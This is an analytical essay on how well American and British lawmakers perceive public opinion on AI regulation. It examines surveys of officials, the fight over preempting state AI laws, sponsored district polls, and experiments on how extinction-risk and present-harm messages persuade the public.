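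The most useful results in a sponsored poll are often the ones the sponsor didn't want. AIPI had no reason to want only 53% support for the Frontier Model Division, and the Chamber would surely have liked a majority against the bill. A lawmaker with both questionnaires could have learned from AIPI's that the new agency was a weak point, and from the Chamber's that fewer than half of voters said they opposed the bill even when given a one-sided case against it.

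## American lawmakers and voters on AI regulation

In early October 2026, clear majorities of American voters wanted stricter rules on AI, but Congress had not yet passed a law regulating it. Lawmakers may know what the public thinks and have other reasons for doing nothing, so their inaction doesn't show that they misjudge public opinion. Because there are no lawmakers' estimates of public support to check, the evidence has to come from what they want themselves, how they vote, and how they react when researchers show them polls on other issues.

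### What officials and their aides want

Because politicians tend to project, their own views on AI are a clue to what they would guess about the public's.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second covered 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and went from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

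The officials also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, they were almost evenly split on whether its overall effects up to 2100 would be good (37%) or bad (35%). In 2023, 55% expected bad effects and 22% expected good ones. Pew's surveys showed a similar jump in public concern over roughly the same period, so an official who assumed the public shared their views would have correctly guessed that public concern had risen, even without looking at a poll.

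Local officials have no vote on federal law, and 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. State legislators are more directly involved in AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey e-mailed to 7,355 of them in December 2021. Only 129 offices (about 2%) took part, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. Of those who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

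The parties disagreed more about how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation and 33% less formal oversight. Among Republicans, 38% preferred formal regulation, 53% less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

The newest evidence comes from Capitol Pulse, a survey of congressional aides. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI and 37% wanted only federal ones, with almost no party difference. In another Capitol Pulse survey, 77% of Republican aides and 96% of Democratic aides chose government over private industry as AI's regulator. HillFaith gives no sample size, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It reports that 86% of all aides chose government, which is about the midpoint between the two parties' figures. But it also reports 88% among aides over 30 and 94%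 among younger ones, and the overall figure can't be lower than both.

The table shows these results next to the closest questions asked of the public, which come from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), Pew, the 2024 joint California poll and Gallup.

| Officials and aides | % | The public | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2023: the government should regulate AI | 74 | Adults, 2025: the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety | 68 |
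| State legislators, 2021–22: AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 73 | Adults, 2021: more concerned than excited, leaving out those who felt both equally | 67 |
| Congressional aides, 2026: AI needs both federal and state rules | 57 | California voters, 2024: the state should take the lead if Congress does nothing | 47 |
| Republican aides, 2026: government should regulate AI, not private industry | 77 | Republicans: keep AI safety rules even if development slows | 79 |
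| Democratic aides, 2026: government should regulate AI, not private industry | 96 | Democrats: keep AI safety rules even if development slows | 88 |

Only the comparison for local officials uses similar questions, and those surveys are two years apart. Question wording also matters. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes an April 2025 poll in which 58% of Americans agreed that the government should "strictly" regulate AI, ten points below the Ipsos figure. A poll closer in time to the 2023 survey of officials asked a more specific question, whether voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Axios reported in August 2023 that 56% did and 14% did not, so supporters made up 80% of those with an opinion.

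The questions match less closely for state legislators, who had to choose between two statements about risk and innovation, while Pew asked about feelings. Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions from an earlier survey of the public but mainly used the answers to compare the two parties.

The comparison for the mix of federal and state rules is the weakest, because Californians said only what their own state should do if Congress failed to act. Voters may also be less sure than aides that government should be in charge. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, women and younger voters leaned toward letting the tech industry monitor its own creations, and about one in ten voters wanted no regulation.

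Officials who answer a survey about AI policy are probably more interested in it than colleagues who don't, so these samples may overstate officials' support for rules. Still, officials don't look much less willing to regulate than the public in any of these comparisons. If they assume the public shares their views, they should at least get the direction of public opinion right.

### The attempt to block state laws

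The dispute over preemption is a better test of what lawmakers do than general support for regulation, which is easy to give. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's spending and tax bill. Eichen and colleagues explain that any state that passed AI regulation would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure.

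AI companies had argued that state laws would hamper the technology's development. That argument is about what is good for the country and could be right even if every voter disagreed. It is hard to find a backer of the moratorium who said that voters wanted it, so there is no clear claim about public opinion to check against the polls.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Political scientists Eichen and colleagues say this put lawmakers in line with the public, since majorities of Democrats (66%) and Republicans (54%) in their poll wanted strict regulation. But the poll question didn't mention the states. Someone who wants strict rules could want Congress to write them for the whole country and stop the states from interfering.

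The vote is also weak evidence that senators had judged public opinion correctly. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, as had many state legislators and attorneys general, who had their own powers to protect. A Republican senator could have voted to remove it to satisfy the governor, without considering public opinion. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to fail.

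In December 2025, after a renewed attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill had failed, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft paired the freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

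A package like this is hard to compare with public opinion because voters may like one half and dislike the other. In a national survey from February 2026, 74% of adults favored letting the government audit AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan (Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026)). The audits in the draft are somewhat different, and the survey's published results on AI don't cover state laws. A pollster would have had to describe both halves and ask about them together to learn what voters thought of the bargain.

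### Polls in the sponsors' own districts

On the day the draft came out, a group that campaigns against large technology companies published polls from both representatives' districts. It had paid for them, and it opposed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) gives these results for likely voters:

| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
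|---|---|---|
| Dates in May 2026 | 14–15 | 19–20 |
| Voters surveyed | 866 | 637 |
| Margin of error (points) | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic risk from AI | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who favors weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening the state's chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who favors weakening them | 53% | 66% |

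These are among the few polls that measure opinion in the districts of particular lawmakers working on AI. If the numbers are sound, Obernolte and Trahan were at odds with most of their likely voters. However, both polls ended at least two weeks before the draft came out, so no respondent could have read it. The press release also uses the opponents' description of the representatives' plans, calling them "efforts to weaken" existing laws. Obernolte and Trahan would presumably have said they were replacing a patchwork of state laws with a national law. Like the sponsored polls on SB 1047, these are better evidence of how voters react to one side's account than of what they would think after hearing both.

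The answers about candidates need even more caution. Respondents can say "less likely" without having to act on it, and some who say it would never have voted for that candidate. In Trahan's district, the pollster also asked about policies backed by "the same Big Tech executives" who were funding Trump's ballroom and campaign. 51% had serious concerns, fewer than one might expect from that wording in a district that elects a Democrat.

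In Obernolte's district, at least 13% of voters opposed weakening the laws on catastrophic risk but did not say they would hold it against a candidate. The campaign group had no reason to want that result, and a representative who noticed it might feel fairly safe.

McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but saw no quick path to a law. Lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills by then, but the preemption dispute was still unresolved at the midterms. In early December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it might also produce a federal standard.

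### Whether voters think lawmakers take the risks seriously

Reuters and Ipsos asked voters about lawmakers' attitude to AI in a six-day poll that ended on October 5, 2026. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

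The poll began just after Trump announced that several AI companies would voluntarily follow safety principles, including independent audits. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll, notes that the agreement set no penalty for breaking these principles. Most voters were evidently not convinced by the announcement. In an AP-NORC poll published the same week, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

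Party loyalty affects answers like these. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI rules, but about a third faulted the administration. So more than a quarter wanted stricter rules and did not blame Trump for the lack of them. A Republican in Congress who votes against new rules may disagree with most Republican voters and still hear few complaints from them.

In the same poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. A politician who has spent years campaigning on immigration might well underestimate how many voters see AI as a threat. But voters rated each threat separately, so the result doesn't mean they would rather hear about AI than immigration.

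In the competitive states and districts that the Program for Public Consultation surveyed, people estimated on average that federal officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35% of the time. The estimate covers all issues, not just AI, and nobody has checked it against a count of real decisions. It does show that many voters expect to lose even when they are in the majority, which may be one reason they don't punish lawmakers more for going against the majority.

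### Three explanations for the gap

When lawmakers don't pass a popular rule, they may be underestimating support for it. Or they may know it is popular but think that few people will base their vote on it, or that it is a bad idea.

| Explanation | Lawmakers' guess of public support | Likely effect of showing them a poll on support |
|---|---|---|
| They misperceive opinion | Too low | Some change their position |
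| They think AI moves few votes | About right | Little, unless it also shows that votes are at stake |
| They disagree with the public | About right | Little, though they may explain themselves better |

Without lawmakers' guesses about public opinion on AI, the case that they misperceive it rests on analogy with older issues, on which American politicians and their aides have misjudged opinion by wide margins. Politicians' errors in earlier studies averaged about 18 points. A lawmaker who underestimated support for a federal AI agency by that much would put it at 62% instead of 80%, and would still see a clear majority. With the same error, the lawmaker would think that only 38% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening the laws on catastrophic risk, when the poll found 56%. Misperception could therefore explain support for preemption more easily than the failure to create an agency.

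But politicians can overlook a big majority, as their errors on background checks for gun buyers showed. The main reason to expect smaller errors on AI is that officials of both parties seem to want regulation themselves, whereas Republican politicians often personally opposed gun control. That is only partly reassuring, because congressional aides who favored a policy still tended to underestimate public support for it.

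There is better evidence that lawmakers think AI changes few votes. As the Senate entered its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a fairly weak one about electricity costs. Electricity costs were also voters' main complaint about data centers, so the politicians who chose that issue could probably read public opinion.

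Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about advanced AI, said that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be, according to 商傳媒. The polls on issue importance support his claim that it is not their top concern.

Lawmakers could still underestimate how much voters care. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These voters were rating AI on its own, though. Rankings of AI against other issues would have given legislators a more accurate idea of what decided votes that autumn.

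Deliberate disagreement with the public is easiest to see in the White House. Trump has openly argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Far more said it of keeping AI under human control. Trump's priorities are close to the reverse of the public's. This doesn't prove that he knows what the public's priorities are, since he could have reasons for his policy and also wrongly believe that it is popular.

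Many voters find arguments against AI regulation convincing but still support regulation. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against testing and auditing AI programs convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. But more people (77% to 84%) found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79% ultimately supported a government test for AI that makes important decisions about people. A lawmaker who hears voters say that rules could hold back innovation could therefore wrongly conclude that they oppose the rules.

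When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whom it was most important to listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. This finding fits two explanations equally well. A legislator who listens to companies may come to believe that a rule is harmful, which is disagreement, or that voters don't want it, which is misperception. The legislator's vote won't show which happened.

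Bills can also fail because supporters of regulation disagree on the details. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their interview videos. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required employers who relied on such systems to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Polls that ask about "regulation" don't distinguish between these two kinds of rule. House Democrats who rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft may have wanted AI regulation as much as anyone, but someone counting only the bills passed couldn't tell their opposition from indifference.

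On the evidence so far, most members of Congress probably know that voters favor regulating AI. Their inaction in 2026 seems to have less to do with misreading public opinion than with real disagreement, disputes over preemption, and an expectation that few voters will punish them for it. Lawmakers are probably more likely to misjudge opinion on narrower questions, such as how many people in a district would mind if Congress overrode a particular state law, because they have seen little polling on those questions and much of it comes from campaigners.

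### Whether showing lawmakers the polls would help

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to correct state legislators' mistakes about their constituents' opinions by giving them free polling. They used a large national survey to estimate opinion in 2,346 legislators' districts on eight issues, including the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers, and built a website to display the results. In the first experiment, which began in October 2017, each legislator could see figures for four randomly chosen issues. Half were offered figures for their own district, while the rest were offered only figures for their region of the country. The regional figures served as a placebo because a region is far too large for its average to reveal much about one district.

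Despite three rounds of e-mails and a round of phone calls, only 11% of the legislators logged in to the website. Democrats did so more often than Republicans (14% compared with 8%), although Republicans had made larger errors in earlier research. A researcher with no visible connection to the website then asked legislators to estimate opinion in their districts. Among those who had logged in, estimates were off by an average of 17.5 points on issues where they could see their own district's figures, and by 17.9 points on issues where they had no figures. In a second experiment, only 2.3% opened the data.

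Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information, but the low numbers could equally mean that busy legislators ignore unsolicited e-mail. The result on accuracy is also less certain than it sounds, because only 55 of the legislators who had logged in during the first experiment answered the follow-up survey. The data could not rule out an improvement of up to six points, a third of the average error. The survey came at least two weeks after the last invitation, so some legislators may have learned the figures and forgotten them. About two thirds of the legislators surveyed said that polling would make them more likely to follow constituents' preferences than to try to change them.

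*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira, 2021) used a different method and got a more hopeful result. It first compared what Swedish members of parliament believed about their party's voters with surveys of those voters, on 24 issues between 1985 and 2006. Members were about 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority view when white-collar voters disagreed with it. This effect appeared weaker among members who often met blue-collar unions. These results suggest that politicians misjudge public opinion partly because they hear more from some voters than from others.

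Pereira then tested a remedy on 2,917 local officials in Switzerland, shortly before two national referendums in November 2018. One proposal would have put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidized farmers who let their cows keep their horns. Each official predicted the vote in their own municipality, so Pereira could compare the predictions with the actual results instead of a poll.

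One group of officials only made predictions. A second group first guessed how many residents were, for example, born abroad or supporters of a particular party, then saw the true figures and were reminded to take them into account. This made them 6.4 percentage points more likely to name the winning side on the treaty question. The gain on the cow question was about three points and could have been due to chance. Across both referendums, the gain was about five points, compared with average accuracy of 72%. A third group received the same figures plus Pereira's warning about projection, which did not improve accuracy further.

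A five-point gain is small, and these officials made their predictions minutes after seeing the figures. The method might also work less well for AI. Officials can better predict a town's vote on a nationalist proposal if they know how many nationalists live there, but until the parties began to move apart in 2026, the number of Republicans in a district was a poor guide to its views on AI.

Another experiment suggests that timing matters. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a one-time tax rebate just before the legislature voted on it, and sent the results to some of the legislators. Those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. They faced a single, imminent vote on an issue that few people had written to them about. Many state AI bills resemble the rebate more than they resemble background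 checks or the minimum wage, on which Kalla and Porter's legislators had been hearing from voters for years. A neutral poll that arrives in the week of a vote on an AI bill therefore has a better chance of influencing legislators than Kalla and Porter's results would suggest.

Another poll showing 80% support for a rule would help only lawmakers who had misjudged the level of support. Lawmakers who already know that most constituents want the rule, but doubt that it will affect anyone's vote, would learn nothing new from it. They might learn more from a poll on how much the issue matters to voters, but in 2026 an accurate one would usually have confirmed their doubts and made them less likely to act.

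## Campaigners and the fears they choose to speak about

Some AI campaigners start with the risk of extinction, and others with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs or teenagers confiding in chatbots. Groups funded by the AI industry talk a lot about China. These choices are an imperfect guide to what campaigners think the public believes.

A message can match what people already fear without changing many minds. Suppose 80% of people worry about AI scams and 40% worry about extinction. An advertisement that raises worry about scams to 82% changes fewer minds than one that raises worry about extinction to 50%, even though scams are the more common fear. An ordinary survey can show whether a message matches people's fears, but showing that it persuades them takes an experiment, ideally one that shows the message to a randomly chosen group and compares them with people who didn't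 see it.

### Extinction first

ControlAI, a group campaigning to stop the development of superintelligence, has been talking to British politicians about extinction since late 2024. The statement it asks them to sign begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then describes superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

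In February 2025, ControlAI published the first 16 signatures along with a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports the results.

| Proposed law | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove AI systems are safe before release | 87 |
| No AI systems that can escape their environments | 75 |
| Legal powers for the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models | 74 |
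| No AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful | 63 |
| No AI models that are smarter than humans | 60 |

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that the British public "is very clear about what they want". Miotti was right about the direction of opinion on all five proposals, but people can support all five without fearing extinction. The public is also clearer about safety checks than about a ban, since at least 27% of adults supported the checks but not the ban.

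ControlAI has since moved toward the less popular end of that list. García Martínez, its policy adviser in Britain, describes urging politicians to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). ControlAI also wants a member of parliament to introduce its bill.

### What people choose instead of a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey from June 10 and 11, 2026, in which 1,007 likely American voters had to choose between two policies at a time.

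| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| Required review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Government-led safety standards, or company-led standards | 62 | 24 | 14 |

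A temporary ban, lasting until research proves more powerful systems safe, got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation but only 21% when it was mandatory standards. Many of the 60% of British adults who wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI might likewise have preferred strict standards if YouGov had offered them. This is only a suspicion, because the two surveys come from different countries and used different questions. Still, a campaigner who tells a minister that most voters want a ban should know that the majority could disappear if voters could choose strict standards instead.

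The AI Policy Institute favors regulation, so it has an interest in these results. In January 2026, it published a poll of competitive congressional districts. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called the poll "our polling" and said it showed "we need AI legislation now" (AI Policy Institute, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 2026).

That interest shows in the design of the June survey. The no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI, while the mandatory-standards option mentioned preventing biological weapons and keeping AI under human control. Hardly any organized group defends the first position. Even Leading the Future, the AI industry's biggest political fund, told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation". Mandatory standards therefore won 78% to 8% against an alternative that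 was easy to reject. The questions about voluntary review and company-led standards are fairer, because federal proposals differ on whether review should be voluntary.

The survey's most quotable number is the 86% who favored a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI. Respondents could only agree with the statement, disagree or say they weren't sure. It didn't mention any drawbacks or explain how such a switch would work, so agreement bias could have raised the figure. The institute did publish the full wording, so readers can see these limitations. The survey's general conclusion also has support from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university center with no stake in the matter, which found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

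### Why British politicians signed

By May 5, 2026, 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 in the UK Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to an evaluation by lgonza (2026) and a co-writer. The evaluation is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found. The writers acknowledge this conflict of interest.

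They call the campaign one of the fastest they found in recent British political history. That depends on whether one counts members of the House of Lords. The 93 signatories in Parliament were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 members of parliament (MPs) signed in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months. It had great advantages, including well-known backers and a poll from before its launch showing 61% support for a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject that most politicians knew little about, so its result is impressive for a small group. But the comparison suggests that MPs sign up faster when they can already see what voters want.

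The signatures are weak evidence of what politicians think voters fear. Nearly half of the signatories in Parliament are members of the House of Lords, who are not elected by the public. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 e-mails, but the evaluation attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures to these e-mails.

ControlAI's briefings explain more of the signatures. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots occasionally. One in three signed after a briefing. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting its staff. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate would be lower for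 Parliament as a whole.

But briefings can't account for every signature. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, which leaves roughly 45 politicians who signed without a meeting or before one. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, politicians began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. (García Martínez also describes growth as speeding up. The totals look steadier than that, at about seven new signatures a month from February 2025 to February 2026 and at most eight or so a month from then until May.)

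Beliefs about voters may have played some part in politicians' decisions to sign, because ControlAI tried to influence those beliefs. García Martínez brought ControlAI's YouGov results and recent newspaper articles to meetings as signs of public concern, and politicians often asked to keep the articles. Signatories may well believe that voters want AI regulated, but they may have learned this from the campaigners who asked them to sign.

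Many MPs also had doubts about AI before ControlAI arrived. In the YouGov survey of 108 MPs that Appraise commissioned in May 2023, only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* also reports that 63% thought AI's impact would not be fairly distributed, 9% thought it would, and only 6% believed existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. An MP with these views could sign a call for binding rules without thinking about extinction. The survey didn't ask MPs what they thought their voters believed.

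The campaign did reveal one mistaken belief, though it was about politicians rather than the public. When ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of MPs and staffers, they predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 later signed. This looks a little like pluralistic ignorance, with politicians privately open to the idea but sure that their colleagues weren't. However, the briefings may also have changed minds, in which case the prediction could have been accurate at the time. The statement is also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests, because it attributes the warning to scientists and executives.

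Politicians who speak for the campaign often raise national sovereignty before extinction. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she told Ahmed (2026) that Britain was "being left behind" and relied completely on American and Chinese models, then turned to the risk to humanity. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes another lawmaker urging colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Both politicians seem to expect a British audience to care about sovereignty at least as much as extinction.

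### Whether talk of extinction changes minds

Politicians who sign have usually spent 45 minutes with a well-prepared adviser, while most of the public will see a headline at best. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on the effects of headlines, with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

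The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's length. This change is small, but participants saw only a few headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to examine critics' common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, such readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This was the closest result to distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. There was no such drop in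 the third and largest experiment.

These results are good evidence that readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. For example, if a committee spends its only hearing of the year on superintelligence, it can't use that hearing to examine biased hiring software.

In the experiments, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about existential harms. They expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened.

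A longer conversation may have a larger effect on people who are new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about a book that Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For about an hour, Soares discussed the book with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterward.

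| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Two of the ten self-described experts account for the whole fall in the last row, so that fall means very little. The rise among newcomers is more interesting, but the audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of those who answered both may have felt they ought to agree. The study is decent evidence that curious newcomers can change their minds in an hour, but not that people who would never attend such a talk would do the same.

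### Present harms first

Some people who fear extinction from AI think campaigners should talk about its effects on jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and so find warnings about rapidly improving AI unrealistic, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They hope public pressure over jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks.

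They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and which they credit with influencing both opinion and policy. They say the danger felt real because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This fits the argument about personal experience but fits the argument about death less well, since a film about mass death should have made people look away regardless of what they remembered.

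Trippenbach and colleagues base their picture of the public largely on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But the researchers also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. That is about as many as worry about jobs, so the case for talking about present harms has to rest on how persuasive those harms are.

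To test that, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, a less uniform result than the abstract's statement that it came last "across all demographics".

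With only three messages per theme, one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist scored very badly while the other two messages averaged zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have scored higher. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction supports this, since it suggests that people don't reject catastrophic risks in general. They may respond better when they can picture how the deaths would happen.

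This method also measures which messages people prefer, which is a poor substitute for measuring the messages' effects. Someone who already worries about work will naturally pick the message about jobs, but that message may not change their behavior. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a campaign that wants people to sign petitions and contact their representatives.

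In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a more political version of the argument, claiming that public frustration with AI is more widespread than people in AI safety seem to realize. It is one of the few published claims that a particular group of advocates underestimates public feeling, but the evidence is thin. Part of it is cheerful social media comments about an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and people who post such comments are hardly typical of the public.

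The essay also misreports a result. It says existential risk is "last on the public's list of AI concerns across every demographic", citing the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The figures appear to come from the message test, which ranked 18 sentences by how compelling people found them. A politician who relied on the essay would conclude that few people worry about losing control of AI, but the same researchers put the share at around 60%.

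Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, gives the essay a better argument. McCoy says of jobs and similar worries that "these are the things that people are feeling right now", and adds that this doesn't mean people reject the idea of dangerous AI. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a movement that tries to address everybody's complaints may drop extinction from its demands, and could waste the field's reputation for expertise. They disagree about whether a mass movement would end up with the right laws, but don't seem to disagree much about public opinion, since Leicht thinks most people vaguely support regulating AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle the disagreement about laws, because even if voters keep two worries in mind, a bill's sponsors can cut one of them from the bill.

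Democratic campaign research provides some evidence that messages about present harms persuade people. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarizes experiments on more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. This is a stronger test than asking people which message they like, but it measures support for a party rather than worry about AI. The videos also differed in ways other than topic.

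Blue Rose's example script tells viewers that AI will probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors rapid innovation, objects that this figure has no credible basis. The complaint is fair and shows a danger in judging messages only by their effects, since an invented number might persuade people better than a true one.

ITIF is less fair when it accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. That finding is on the same slide as the alarming one that ITIF says got the attention. The slide also includes a result that ITIF leaves out, that pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18% when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society.

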